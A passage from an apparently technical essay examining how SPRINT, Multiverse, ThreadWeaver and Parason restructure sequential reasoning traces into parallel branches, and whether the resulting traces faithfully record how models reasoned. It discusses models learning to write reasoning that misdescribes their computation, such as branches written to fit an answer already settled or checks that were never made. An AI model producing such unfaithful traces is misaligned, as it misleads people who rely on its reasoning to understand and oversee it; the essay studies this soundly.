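SPRINT has no comparable cleanup, so its published parabola example still contains the words "as before", which reveal a dependence the annotator missed. ThreadWeaver's instructions list that phrase for removal. But a reference from one branch to another is often the clearest evidence that an annotator separated steps that belong together. When ThreadWeaver's reviewer finds such a reference, it can only reword or delete it, because the output format doesn't let it report that the branches were never independent.

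Not every reference is evidence of a mistake. In the 20! problem, the line on prime 3 could begin with "Similarly" without using anything from the line on prime 2, and deleting the word would lose very little. But both pipelines remove references that mark real dependencies as well as harmless ones.

### Outlines for finished branches

ThreadWeaver writes its outlines after the branches are complete. In a new call, the model receives the text before the fork, the finished branches and an empty slot for each outline. It must write each outline as if a mathematician had planned the branch from the earlier text, "without access to the content in the parallel segment". The outline must not reveal results or use phrases such as "rule out that", which would suggest the conclusion was already known.

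These rules are needed because the fine-tuned model will have to write its outlines before any branch exists, so examples that announced results in advance would teach it to guess them. But the model that writes the example outlines has the branches in front of it and must produce one outline for each, in order, so it knows how many approaches the source model took and what they were. Its outlines leave out the results but still reveal the choice of approaches, which the source model may have made only as it went along. Lian and colleagues still describe the outlines as "derived strictly from the provided context" and suggest that they could be used for evaluating interpretability.

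For the triangle, the outlines would list Heron's formula and the height method side by side. In the source trace, the height method appears only after the Heron's formula calculation and the first expressions of doubt about its result.

In Multiverse, Gemini writes a goal for each branch and a conclusion for the whole group. Yang and colleagues ask for goals that state what a branch will determine, without saying how. One of their training examples, about constructing a set of points on a sphere, breaks this rule. Its first goal names the theorem to use, and its second describes a step-by-step construction "while addressing potential difficulties". The second branch encounters those difficulties only while reasoning.

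SPRINT's plans come from DeepSeek-R1's trace, but GPT-4o writes the instructions for each executor, the model call that carries out a planned task. GPT-4o writes them while dividing the trace into plans and executions, so the work that each instruction is supposed to produce is already in its input. In the parabola example, the instruction for the calculus branch is to find the x-coordinate, but DeepSeek-R1's work in that branch also gives the y-coordinate.

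SPRINT also adds labels such as "Based on execution_2.1" to the later plans. In the published example, these labels match the dependency graph that GPT-4o-mini produced. GPT-4o-mini's judgement about dependencies therefore appears in the trace as if the reasoning model had stated it.

Hindsight is easiest to see in the example that Zhang and colleagues use to explain Parason's format, the puzzle of making 24 from 6, 9, 9 and 10. The second subtask in the outline is to try dividing 9 × 10 and use the remaining 6 and 9, which nearly gives away the solution, 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9. In the source trace, DeepSeek-R1 found this solution only after about ten failed ideas. The outline entries for the individual trials also include their results, and the entry for the successful one ends with "This works." The example is only an illustration, so the outlines in Parason's training data may reveal less.

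### Branches the source model never wrote

Parason's training data also contains new reasoning. Zhang and colleagues reuse ThreadWeaver traces that Qwen3-8B originally wrote, and when a parallel group consists of trials, they have the same model generate extra branches. Gemini 3 Flash then writes an outline entry for each trial.

Adding branches is a sensible way to teach a model to search more widely. The extra branches come from the same model as the original trace, so they may well resemble attempts it could have made, but it didn't make them in that trace. If the original trace tried two substitutions and the finished example shows four, a reader can't tell which two the model had tried before it wrote the next step. Unless the pipeline also rewrites the text after the join, that text can't have drawn on the added branches, even though they appear before it.

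Zhang and colleagues say their conversion doesn't change the "final semantics" of a trace. That may be true of the conclusion, but the extra branches change the search that leads to it.

Conversion can also remove attempts. The Parason version of the puzzle leaves out several of DeepSeek-R1's failed ideas, including the division of 90 by 4 that may have prompted the solution. The solution is now the only trial in its group, so it looks as if the model went straight to it after deciding to divide 9 × 10.

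### Five kinds of misreport

These edits can give a false account of the source model's reasoning in five ways:

- Order: the text changes the sequence of steps, or presents steps that followed one another as simultaneous.
- Independence: the text presents a branch as separate from another when the source model used something from it.
- Foresight: the text announces in advance something that the source model arrived at later.
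- Authorship: the text presents words or calculations from an annotator, or from a different run, as part of the original reasoning.
- Omission: the text leaves out something that the source model wrote.

A single edit can cause more than one of these. Here is how the triangle trace might look after a conversion in the style of Multiverse:

```
OUTLINE    1. Find the area with Heron's formula.
           2. Find the area from the height onto the side of 14.
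BRANCH 1   Half of 13 + 14 + 15 is 21. The product 21 × 8 × 7 × 6
           is 7056, and its square root is 84.
BRANCH 2   The height meets the side of 14 at a distance x from one end.
           13² − x² = 15² − (14 − x)², so x = 5 and the height is 12.
           The area is 14 × 12 ÷ 2 = 84.
JOIN       Both methods give an area of 84.
```

| Change | Kind of misreport |
|---|---|
| The outline announces both methods before either begins | Foresight, order |
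| The doubt in line 3 disappears | Omission |
| "Alternatively" disappears from line 4 | Order |
| An equation for x replaces the use of 84 in line 5 | Independence, authorship |
| The test in line 6 disappears | Omission |
| The join says that the two methods agree | Authorship |

The mathematics is correct and the answer hasn't changed. But a reader studying how the model checks its work would conclude that it solves the problem again, when in the source trace it tested the answer it already had.

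ThreadWeaver's edits would damage this passage less. The doubt in line 3 and the test in line 6 could both stay, and ThreadWeaver would not add an equation or a sentence at the join. But the outlines would still mention the second method too early, and deleting "With the area from before" would still make the second branch look independent.

### How much small edits preserve

The developers make different claims about what conversion preserves. Biju and colleagues say SPRINT closely preserves "the original data distribution", Yang and colleagues say Multiverse preserves data quality, and Zhang and colleagues refer to final semantics. A converted trace could meet any of these standards and still misdescribe how the source model reached its answer. Lian and colleagues make the claim most relevant to faithfulness. They argue that ThreadWeaver preserves the model's "original reasoning semantics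 through minimal localized edits", because it extracts lines from the trace instead of regenerating the solution.

The figures from Lian and colleagues suggest that the edits are small. The average trace grew from 10,377 tokens to 11,143. With about 16 branches per trace, that is fewer than 50 extra tokens per branch, roughly what an outline and its markers would need. Additions and deletions could partly cancel out, but the totals show no sign of wholesale rewriting. Of about 53,000 source traces, 36,296 had a correct answer and a valid structure. Lian and colleagues sampled only 1,000 of these for rewriting, so the final yield of 959 doesn't mean that most conversions failed.

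This approach largely preserves the order of the steps. A reader who ignores ThreadWeaver's outlines and branch markers can still read the steps in the order Qwen3-8B wrote them. Multiverse also keeps its branches in the original order, although the rewriting could rearrange sentences within them. SPRINT doesn't guarantee the original order, because it moves all the plans in a stage ahead of the executions.

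Small edits also limit how much can be lost, and both ThreadWeaver and Multiverse tell their annotators to keep abandoned attempts. But when ThreadWeaver does remove text, it targets the words that connect one branch to another, which a reader would often need to understand why the model changed direction.

Multiverse's rewriting can lose more of the source trace, including expressions of doubt. The sphere example keeps some uncertainty, since both branches include statements that no clear way to construct the set has been found. But these statements are in the impersonal style of a textbook, so the reader can't tell when doubt appeared in the source trace or what the model did in response.

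The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much harm it does to claims of independence. Deleting "With the area from before" removes fewer than 30 of the triangle trace's 307 characters, but it hides the clearest sign that the second method used the first method's answer. The deletion does little harm if the annotator's label is right, but if the label is wrong, it hides the mistake from anyone who might have caught it. Lian and colleagues say they filtered the rewritten traces for both format and "semantic alignment", but their step-by-step account of the final filter describes only checks on formatting and structure, which wouldn't detect a missing explanation for the 84.

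The argument from small edits doesn't apply to foresight, because an outline is an addition. Even if a pipeline copied every branch perfectly, placing a plan in front would make the branches look as if they were carrying out that plan. ThreadWeaver's ban on revealing results reduces the problem, but the outline still presents the approaches as if the model had chosen them together at the start.

The systems vary widely in how much of the source model's text they keep. Most of the words in a ThreadWeaver branch are still Qwen3-8B's, while in Multiverse, Gemini may have reworded every sentence in a branch. Parason's added trials come from the source model but were not part of the reasoning that the trace is supposed to record. A reader who knows how these pipelines work can discount the outlines and executor instructions, because they have their own markers. Rewritten sentences and added trials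 are unmarked, so they look the same as the source model's original reasoning.

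## What a model learns by imitating restructured traces

A restructured trace that misdescribes the source model's reasoning may still describe the reasoning of the model trained on it. In the triangle example, the source model used Heron's formula, doubted the result and only then thought of a second method. A model trained on the converted text might plan both methods at the start and carry them out separately. Or it might find the area in some other way, and write an outline and two branches only because its training examples had them. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't favour the first outcome over the second.

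### What imitation rewards

For an example text of n tokens, supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce the loss:

L = −[log P(x₁ | c₁) + log P(x₂ | c₂) + … + log P(xₙ | cₙ)]

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and cₜ is all the context available to the model when it predicts that token. The loss is low when the model gives each token of the example a high probability, but it doesn't measure how the model arrived at that probability. Suppose one model calculates the exponent of 3 in 20! by adding 6, 2 and 0, while another has memorized that the exponent is 8. If both give the token "8" a probability of 0.99, both have a loss of about 0.01 on that token, so the loss gives no reason to change how either model gets the answer.

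The context cₜ does matter, because it limits what the model can draw on. ThreadWeaver and Multiverse change the attention mask during training so that no branch can attend to another. Biju and colleagues instead fine-tune SPRINT's model to write all plans and executions as one continuous text, so a later execution can presumably use an earlier one from the same stage.

The two approaches teach different things when an annotator has missed a dependence. Take the triangle trace after a reviewer has deleted "With the area from before", so that the second branch simply states 2 × 84 ÷ 14 = 12. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "84" a probability of 0.90 when it can see the Heron's formula branch and 0.10 when it can't:

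```
First branch visible:   −ln 0.90 = 0.11
First branch hidden:    −ln 0.10 = 2.30
```

If the model can see the first branch, the loss is already low, so it can keep copying the 84 from a branch that the text presents as separate. Hiding the first branch makes the loss high, which pushes the model to produce 84 with no visible source. It might learn to calculate the area internally, or to guess a number that makes the rest of the branch correct. The mask keeps the branches separate, but when the labels miss a dependence, it also trains the model to write unexplained results. Nobody knows how common this is, because the error rate of the dependency labels is unknown.

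ThreadWeaver trains the model to write the same second branch both with the first branch hidden and with it visible. For the visible case, Lian and colleagues add each complete trace as an extra example, with all earlier text visible, so that the model can also run sequentially. In these extra examples, the model could use the first branch's result, but the pipeline has removed phrases such as "as before". Training therefore makes cross-references less likely in the only setting where they could be accurate.

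### Separate work or the appearance of it

A model trained on restructured traces may learn to reason in independent branches, where each branch does its own part of the work and the outline guides what the branches do. It may instead learn only the layout, and produce the same markers and headings around reasoning that is organized differently. The finished text can look identical in both cases, but published examples sometimes show a mismatch between the layout and the reasoning.

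Lian and colleagues describe one example as a failure case. The problem is to find how many zeros are at the end of 42!, which depends on how many times 5 divides it. One branch was supposed to do this calculation and the other to check the method on smaller factorials. According to Lian and colleagues, both branches did both jobs, so the work was divided only in the outline. The paper prints short summaries instead of the full branches. In these, the first branch deals with 42! and the second with 10! and 25!, so a reader who had only the summaries would think the model had followed its plan.

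Their successful example has a milder version of the same problem. The model had to evaluate sin(arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5) · sin(arcsin 0.5 − arcsin 0.4), which equals 0.09. The outline for the first branch was to expand the product into a difference of two squares. In that branch, the model tried the expansion but switched to a different identity because the expansion was cumbersome. The switch appears in the text, so a reader can still follow what happened, and the outline accurately records the initial plan.

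The model then forked again. One new branch calculated the exact value, while the other repeated a numerical estimate from the first fork. According to the outline, the second branch was supposed to compare its estimate with the exact result, but in parallel mode it had no access to that result. Its summary reports a close match with 0.09, but that figure could have come from the earlier estimate, so the branch may never have made the comparison.

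Multiverse-32B can be run with or without the words "in parallel" in its prompt, which allows a comparison within a single model. On AIME24, the 2024 mathematics competition, adding the words raised the number of tokens per sequential step from 1.04 to 1.18, and accuracy went from 52.1% to 53.8%. On GPQA Diamond, tokens per step stayed at 1.17, and accuracy went from 63.6% to 60.7%. Accuracy therefore has no consistent relation to the amount of parallel structure. One would expect this if the structure were partly presentation, but a model with two equally good ways of reasoning could produce the same results.

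### Comparisons with sequential training

The developers compared models trained on restructured traces with models trained on sequential ones. The results date from 2025 and cover models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Countdown is a puzzle in which the model must reach a target using four given numbers.

| System and model size | Benchmark | Restructured | Sequential |
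|---|---|---|---|
| SPRINT, 7 billion | MATH-500 | 92.5% | 91.0% |
| SPRINT, 7 billion | GPQA Diamond | 51.0% | 50.5% |
| SPRINT, 7 billion | Countdown | 85.9% | 84.9% |
| Multiverse, 32 billion | AIME24 | 53.8% | 54.6% |
| Multiverse, 32 billion | AIME25 | 45.8% | 45.0% |
| Multiverse, 32 billion | MATH-500 | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| Multiverse, 32 billion | GPQA Diamond | 60.7% | 61.6% |
| ThreadWeaver, 4 billion | AIME24 | 32.4% | 37.4% |
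| ThreadWeaver, 8 billion | AIME24 | 45.5% | 55.1% |

SPRINT offers the cleanest comparison because Biju and colleagues trained both models on the same 1,700 DeepSeek-R1 traces, restructured for SPRINT and left in order for the other model. SPRINT scored higher on MATH-500 by seven or eight questions out of 500, which is less than one standard error if the two scores are treated as independent samples. Biju and colleagues attribute the higher score to separate executions, which stop one result from influencing another. If they are right, the branches work independently. But they did not report testing this explanation, for example by running the same model with all the branches visible. SPRINT also generated about a quarter more text, 3,622 tokens per problem against 2,880, and the additional reasoning alone may have raised its score.

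Multiverse's control model is a limited test of restructuring. Yang and colleagues trained it on the same data "without any control tags or extra Map and Reduce stages", which are the outlines and conclusions. Gemini rewrites the branches in the same step that adds those stages, so removing the stages would leave Gemini's wording in the branches. The control was apparently trained on rewritten text too, though Yang and colleagues don't say so outright. If so, the comparison measures the effect of the tags, outlines, conclusions and attention mask, but not of the rewriting.

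The other comparison is with s1.1-32B, which was trained on the original sequential traces. It scored 52.9% on AIME24, 41.7% on AIME25, 93.4% on MATH-500 and 62.6% on GPQA Diamond, so it was behind Multiverse-32B on two benchmarks and ahead on two. But a different group trained it, and Multiverse-32B was also trained on the original traces, because its training moved gradually from entirely sequential to entirely parallel examples over eight passes through the data. Neither comparison isolates the effect of training on rewritten traces.

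ThreadWeaver is an exception to the general pattern of near-equal scores. Lian and colleagues describe the loss from parallel training as roughly 5 percentage points for both model sizes, but it was 9.6 for the larger model. The control used 1,000 randomly chosen sequential traces rather than the originals of the 959 converted ones, so the comparison is less closely matched than SPRINT's. The loss was much smaller for the version of Qwen3-8B that had already learned to reason at length, whose score fell from 76.0% to 74.5% after training on the converted traces.

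None of these differences is evidence about faithfulness. Two models that give the same answer to every question have the same accuracy, even if one works through its branches and uses their results at the join while the other settles on an answer first and writes branches to fit. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests faithfulness by altering models' reasoning, makes the general point that accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning. A model can follow its stated reasoning to a wrong answer, or silently correct a mistake in its trace and answer correctly.

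Accuracy is also a weak check on the quality of the conversion. *Compress-Distill* (2026) trains models on traces that another model has shortened, which carries much the same risk. The shortening model could drop a case from a proof or invent a constant, and the trace would still look like a good training example because the pipeline attaches the verified answer unchanged. The student would then learn to imitate the error. The paper treats the difference in the students' accuracy as only an indirect bound on the damage, since a lower score could mean that the trace lost an important step or that the student failed to learn the shorter format. It therefore checks the traces separately.

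### Training on traces that are wrong on purpose

Several experiments have shown how much can be wrong with a training trace before the trained model becomes less accurate. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, then repeated the training with damaged versions of those traces. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

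| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the model before fine-tuning) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of the digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All the digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3% |
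| All the steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All the steps deleted, leaving only the written solution | 49.5% |
| All the steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters much more than the content of its steps. That holds when the content is moderately corrupted, but the collapse to 2.7% shows that content still matters. A model that has already learned arithmetic can apparently train on examples with a good deal of false arithmetic without adopting the errors, and still pick up habits such as checking its work and trying again.

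Removing every sentence with a word like "wait" or "alternatively" lowered accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points. Restructuring pipelines remove many of the same words, so a pipeline could delete much of the visible hesitation from its training data with little effect on accuracy.

Shuffling the steps did far more harm, but a restructuring pipeline doesn't order steps at random. A result as good as SPRINT's suggests that the new order usually makes sense, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in that order.

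Models trained on altered traces can also learn to write the signs of reasoning that hasn't taken place. More than 92% of responses from the model trained on fully shuffled traces began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. That model also referred to calculations it had never made. The model trained on steps from other traces sometimes announced a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". Random shuffling makes this habit easy to spot, but a model trained on smoothly edited traces could have it without visible errors.

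Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further by using traces that had nothing to do with the problem. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each example contained a maze, a trace from the search algorithm A\*, and a correct path. A\* ranks each square n by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the distance travelled from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the distance left, here the number of horizontal and vertical steps to the goal if there were no walls. The trace records every square that the algorithm considers or finishes with. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), then h = 1 + 2 = 3, and the first entry is `create 1 3 c0 c3`. Because each entry has an exact meaning, a program can check whether a model's trace is a valid run of A\* on the maze it was given.

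Valmeekam and colleagues then paired each maze and its correct path with the trace from a different maze. A model trained on 500,000 of these examples found a correct path in 83.3% of new mazes of the same type, compared with 79.9% for a model trained on the right traces and 10.0% for one trained on paths alone. None of the correct paths from the model trained on swapped traces came with a valid trace. With a second type of maze, the model trained on swapped traces solved 89.1% and the one trained on the right traces solved 56.2%. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model gave broadly similar results.

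The tokens clearly helped, since models that wrote a trace did far better than the model that didn't, but their description of the maze was false. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, which carry information from one step of the computation to the next, from reasoning text, which is what the same tokens mean to someone reading them as English. A model could store something useful in tokens whose ordinary meaning is irrelevant. It could also benefit just from the extra computation, and the accuracy figures don't show which happened.

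Foreign steps ruined the traces in Li and colleagues' study, while foreign traces did no harm in Valmeekam and colleagues' study. These results need not conflict, because Li and colleagues' mixed traces had no continuity from one step to the next, whereas each swapped A\* trace was still a complete and orderly run of the algorithm. Valmeekam and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when they swapped some of the traces and recovered when they swapped nearly all of them, which suggests that consistency matters more than meaning. Restructured traces are very consistent, with the same markers, the same kind of outline and the same tidy branches in every example. They may therefore be easy to learn from whether or not they describe reasoning that actually took place.

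Training on valid traces doesn't guarantee that a model will produce valid traces either. Valmeekam and colleagues separately tested a model trained only on valid traces. When the model found a correct path, its trace was valid 87.9% of the time for mazes of familiar difficulty, but only 51.8% of the time for the hardest mazes. An invalid trace can't be an accurate account of how A\* found the path, though a valid one may still be unfaithful.

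### When rewriting helps and when it harms

*TraceForge* (2026) describes a pipeline that writes new traces in the style of the student model's own family and pairs them with the teacher's questions and answers. The student learned better from these synthetic traces than from the teacher's real traces for the same questions and answers, even though the synthetic ones don't record how the teacher reached its answers.

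Lian and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 Multiverse examples, which come from DeepSeek-R1. The model scored 62.2% on AIME24, compared with 74.5% when trained on ThreadWeaver's examples, which come from Qwen3-8B itself. They suspect the score was lower because DeepSeek-R1's style was unfamiliar to Qwen3-8B. The two datasets also differ in their problems and in how heavily the annotators rewrote them, so style may not fully explain the gap.

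Writing a trace after seeing the answer seems riskier. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) compares ordinary traces with ones written by a model that was given the correct answer and had to explain it. Using the answer to replace or repair failed traces improved the student, but consistently supplying it made the student worse. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites a controlled study by Lee and colleagues that also found harm from explanations written to fit a known answer, even when that answer was correct.

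Restructuring pipelines keep much more of the original reasoning than this, but their annotators also work with hindsight. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 sometimes created parallel branches by skipping or compressing steps that the student needed. In such cases, hindsight makes the example less faithful to the source and less useful for teaching the student.

Rewriting can damage traces enough to lower the accuracy of models trained on them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites traces so that competitors can't learn from them. On GSM8K, a small Qwen model reached 74.9% after training on clean traces, 13.6% after training on the rewritten ones and 6.1% after training on answers alone. The near-equal scores of SPRINT and Multiverse therefore rule out the possibility that conversion made the traces useless for training,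 but they don't show whether the traces are true.

### Retraining on the model's own parallel traces

To remedy the "post-hoc decomposition" that they acknowledge in GPT-5's conversions, Lian and colleagues retrain the model in three steps:

1. Fine-tune Qwen3-8B on the 959 converted traces.
2. Have the resulting model solve all of the roughly 53,000 training problems in parallel mode.
3. Keep the traces that have a correct answer and valid markers and that meet limits on length and speedup, then train on those.

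This produced 17,491 traces, which differ noticeably from the conversions:

| Average per trace | GPT-5's conversions | Model's own traces |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens inside parallel groups | 77% | 68% |
| Number of parallel groups | 6.26 | 4.00 |
| Tokens in each branch | 541 | 969 |
| Total tokens | 11,143 | 11,176 |
| Total tokens ÷ longest sequential path | 1.35 | 1.22 |

The model forked less often than it appeared to in the traces GPT-5 restructured, and it wrote longer branches. This supports Lian and colleagues' view that some of GPT-5's divisions could be made only after seeing the whole solution.

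Self-training removes several of the misreports that conversion introduces. The model writes its outlines before the branches exist, so the outlines can't draw on hindsight. It writes each branch without seeing the others, so no branch can rely on an unstated step from a neighbouring one. The model that did the reasoning wrote all the text, and the order of the text reflects the order of the work. A self-generated trace is therefore a much more trustworthy record of what the model wrote and when than a converted one.

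Self-training could pass on a habit of writing traces that don't describe the model's computation. The model that generated the new traces had learned from GPT-5's conversions when to fork and how to phrase an outline. If it had also learned to write unfaithful branches, they would enter the new training set as long as the answer was right and the markers were in order, because the filter doesn't test for faithfulness.

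A filter like this can even increase the share of unfaithful traces. Let p be their share before filtering, a the fraction of them that pass, and b the fraction of faithful traces that pass. Their share afterwards is

p′ = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

If a and b are equal, the filter leaves the unfaithful share unchanged (p′ = p). But mistakes in the trace can't affect an answer that the model settles independently of it, so such answers might be correct more often. With invented values of p = 0.30, a = 0.40 and b = 0.30, the unfaithful share rises from 30% to about 36% (0.12 ÷ 0.33). The share could instead fall if correct answers depend on working carefully through the branches. Lian and colleagues report nothing that would distinguish between these possibilities.

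In their results, self-training raised the share of responses in which the model correctly closed its parallel groups from 56.4%, after the first round of fine-tuning, to 77.0%. Accuracy on AIME24 stayed about the same, at 74.5% before and 74.0% after. The extra examples thus made the model better at producing the format but not at mathematics, although the self-trained model did reach a higher score after later reinforcement learning. The improvement isn't purely cosmetic, since many of the malformed responses ran out of space, but it concerns the trace's format, not whether its content is true.

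### No direct before-and-after study

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured a model's faithfulness before and after training on restructured traces. SPRINT, Multiverse and ThreadWeaver report accuracy, speed and the amount of parallel structure, so training on these traces could increase faithfulness, reduce it or barely change it.

The closest studies vary something other than whether the training traces are restructured. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) examines models that reason in internal states without writing text. It changes a problem so that the correct route to the answer changes, then checks whether the model's prediction changes accordingly. It measures faithfulness throughout training instead of only at the end, which would also be useful in a study of restructured traces.

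*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) compares faithfulness scores before and after training on preferences between responses. In 15 traces whose scores had risen substantially on more than one measure, the gain often came from making the written reasoning agree better with the chosen answer, and four of the 15 had a wrong answer. Restructuring also makes traces more consistent, so a model trained on restructured traces could score higher on some tests of faithfulness merely because of that consistency.

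*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that anyone who uses traces as evidence of how a model reasons should test whether the traces represent its decision process, and report the result. Teams that use restructured traces only to make a model faster are not making a claim about how it reasons. But Lian and colleagues also suggest using ThreadWeaver's outlines to evaluate interpretability, which requires evidence beyond accuracy and speed.

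## What the branches can see when the trained model runs

An annotator model that labels two steps of a finished trace as independent may be wrong about how the source model produced them. When a trained model writes new branches, the software that runs it can enforce independence by preventing each branch from using its siblings' text. Multiverse blocks access to that text in the attention calculation, while ThreadWeaver and SPRINT send each branch to the model as a separate request. But in all three systems the branches still share a lot of earlier text, and the same model writes them all.

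### Blocking access inside the model

Attention converts its relevance scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight on token j is

weight(j) = exp(sⱼ + mⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ + mₖ)

where s is the score and m is the mask's entry for that token: 0 if the model may read it, −∞ if not. Because exp(−∞) is 0, a hidden token contributes nothing, however relevant it is. An ordinary mask hides only later tokens. Yang and colleagues changed it so that it also hides each branch from its siblings. Here is the effect on a token in branch 2, with invented scores and one token standing for each piece of text:

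| | Outline | Branch 2 | Branch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Weight with an ordinary mask | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Weight with Multiverse's mask | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |

Nothing can leak through the outline either, because the model processed the outline before branch 1 existed.

Position numbers are another possible leak. Attention uses them to tell how far apart two tokens are. Suppose the text before the branches ends at position 100, branch 1 has 40 tokens and branch 2 has 25:

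| | Ordinary numbering | Multiverse |
|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 | 101–140 | 101–140 |
| Branch 2 | 141–165 | 101–125 |
| Join continues from | 165 | 140 |

With ordinary numbering, branch 2 couldn't start until branch 1 had finished, because branch 2's first position would be unknown. The position gap between the outline and branch 2 would also reveal branch 1's length. Multiverse avoids both problems by starting the branches at the same position. The join continues from the highest position that any branch reached, so no earlier token appears to lie ahead of it.

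The difference between the two modes can be written as probabilities. Let C be everything the branches share, and B₁ and B₂ the texts of the two branches:

```
Parallel mode:     P(B₁, B₂ | C) = P(B₁ | C) · P(B₂ | C)
Sequential mode:   P(B₁, B₂ | C) = P(B₁ | C) · P(B₂ | C, B₁)
```

In parallel mode, the probability of B₂ doesn't depend on B₁ once C is fixed. Annotators can't guarantee this for a source trace, because the source model conditioned on all the earlier text as it wrote.

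### Sending each branch as a separate request

ThreadWeaver gets the same separation without changing how the model runs. Lian and colleagues use an orchestrator, a small program that calls the model repeatedly and decides what text to include each time:

1. The model writes from left to right until it finishes a set of outlines, and the orchestrator stops it there.
2. The orchestrator reads the numbered outline entries.
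3. For each entry, it sends a request containing all the text so far, including every outline entry, followed by a marker with that branch's number.
4. The model completes the requests at the same time, and each one ends when the branch is finished.
5. The orchestrator puts the branches together in order and asks the model to continue, either to the end or to the next set of outlines.

The separation in step 3 is easy to verify because the request for one branch does not contain the text of another. ThreadWeaver needs a special attention mask only in training, to reproduce the context the model will have in these requests.

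SPRINT also uses separate requests, although Biju and colleagues trained its model to write whole traces in one pass. Their software stops the model after each plan or execution and controls what the model will see next. The prompt, as it did in training, still tells the model to carry out its planned tasks "sequentially". An executor could therefore write as though it had read the result of another executor running in parallel, even though it had no access to that result.

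### Reading the branches at the join

A model stores numerical states for the text it has processed, and attention uses them when the model writes later tokens. When all the branches have ended, Multiverse merges their states with those of the earlier text and continues from there without recomputing them. The states for branch 2 are therefore still the ones the model produced without access to branch 1.

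ThreadWeaver's orchestrator joins the branches' texts instead. The model can reuse its states for branch 1, but it has to process branch 2 again, now with branch 1 in front of it. Lian and colleagues mention only the extra time this takes, which they say was not a bottleneck in their experiments. Reprocessing also gives the model a different internal representation of branch 2 from the one it had while writing it, even though the words are the same, and the model continues from this new representation.

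If researchers run a finished ThreadWeaver trace through the model from left to right, they will see the states that the model used after the join. To see the states that produced branch 2, they have to repeat the original request, without branch 1. A test for predictive dependence also has to exclude branch 1 when the model scores branch 2. Otherwise, the test may show an influence that was impossible when the model wrote branch 2.

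After the join, both systems give the model the full text of every branch, so if the conclusion ignores a branch, lack of access can't be the reason. However, a branch may be incomplete, because Multiverse ends any branch that reaches a length limit and SPRINT cuts off any execution at 8,000 tokens. Lian and colleagues suggest that a future version could pass on only the information needed later. A reader would then have to know which parts of each branch were passed on.

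### Text that every branch can read

In parallel mode, branches are independent of one another only given the context they share. If the model had already written in that context that 20! contains 2¹⁸, 3⁸ and 5⁴, as DeepSeek-R1 did in the source trace, every branch could read those exponents. The branch for 3 could copy the 8 and then write a sum that equals it, without access to the branch for 2.

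SPRINT's executors have different contexts. The planner writes its instructions one after another, and each executor starts as soon as its own instruction is complete. It receives the question, all the earlier stages and the current plan up to that point, but not the later instructions. The third executor can therefore read the instructions for the first two, along with any short calculations in the plan so far.

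Biju and colleagues give an example in which SPRINT converts the binary number 10101001110 to base eight in two ways:

| | Executor 1 | Executor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Adds a leading zero: 010101001110 | Converts to decimal: 1358 |
| Stage 2 | Converts 010, 101, 001 and 110 separately: 2516 | Divides 1358 by 8 repeatedly: 2516 |

The next plan calls the agreement "reassuring". Neither executor in stage 2 could read the other's work, but both could read everything from stage 1. The executor that divided 1358 could therefore see the padded binary number, which a model could convert directly to 2516. The division may well have been a real check, but separate execution doesn't establish that it was.

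Shared text can also give both branches the same mistake. Suppose it contains an error in 5% of problems, and both branches always repeat that error. In the remaining problems, each branch goes wrong by itself 5% of the time:

```
One branch wrong:                  0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05  = 9.75%
Both wrong:                        0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05² = 5.24%
Both wrong, if fully independent:  0.0975²             = 0.95%
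```

With these invented numbers, the two branches are both wrong more than five times as often as two independent attempts with the same error rate would be. Two branches from the same model may also share a misconception that appears nowhere in the text. Their agreement is still some evidence for an answer, but weaker evidence than the layout suggests.

### The same text from two computations

Without the orchestrator, ThreadWeaver's model runs in sequential mode, where each branch can read the ones before it. Lian and colleagues recommend parallel mode for fast answers and sequential mode for handling many requests at once. In their timing test on 50 mathematics problems, generation took an average of 142 seconds with the orchestrator on four GPUs and 162 seconds from left to right on one. A busy service could reasonably decide that a 20-second speedup doesn't justify using three more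 GPUs.

The finished text may give little sign of which mode produced it. In the triangle example, branch 2 uses the area, 84, without explaining where it came from. The earlier invented probabilities for that number were 0.90 if the model could see branch 1 and 0.10 if it couldn't. If the two modes are equally common, the probability that the number came from sequential mode is

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10) = 90%

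For the exponent of 3 in 20!, the model might write the correct number with probability 0.99 in either mode, so the same calculation gives 50%. An unexplained number is therefore a clue to the mode, but a reader can learn almost nothing about the mode from a branch that makes sense by itself. The operator would have to keep a record of the requests to establish which mode was used.

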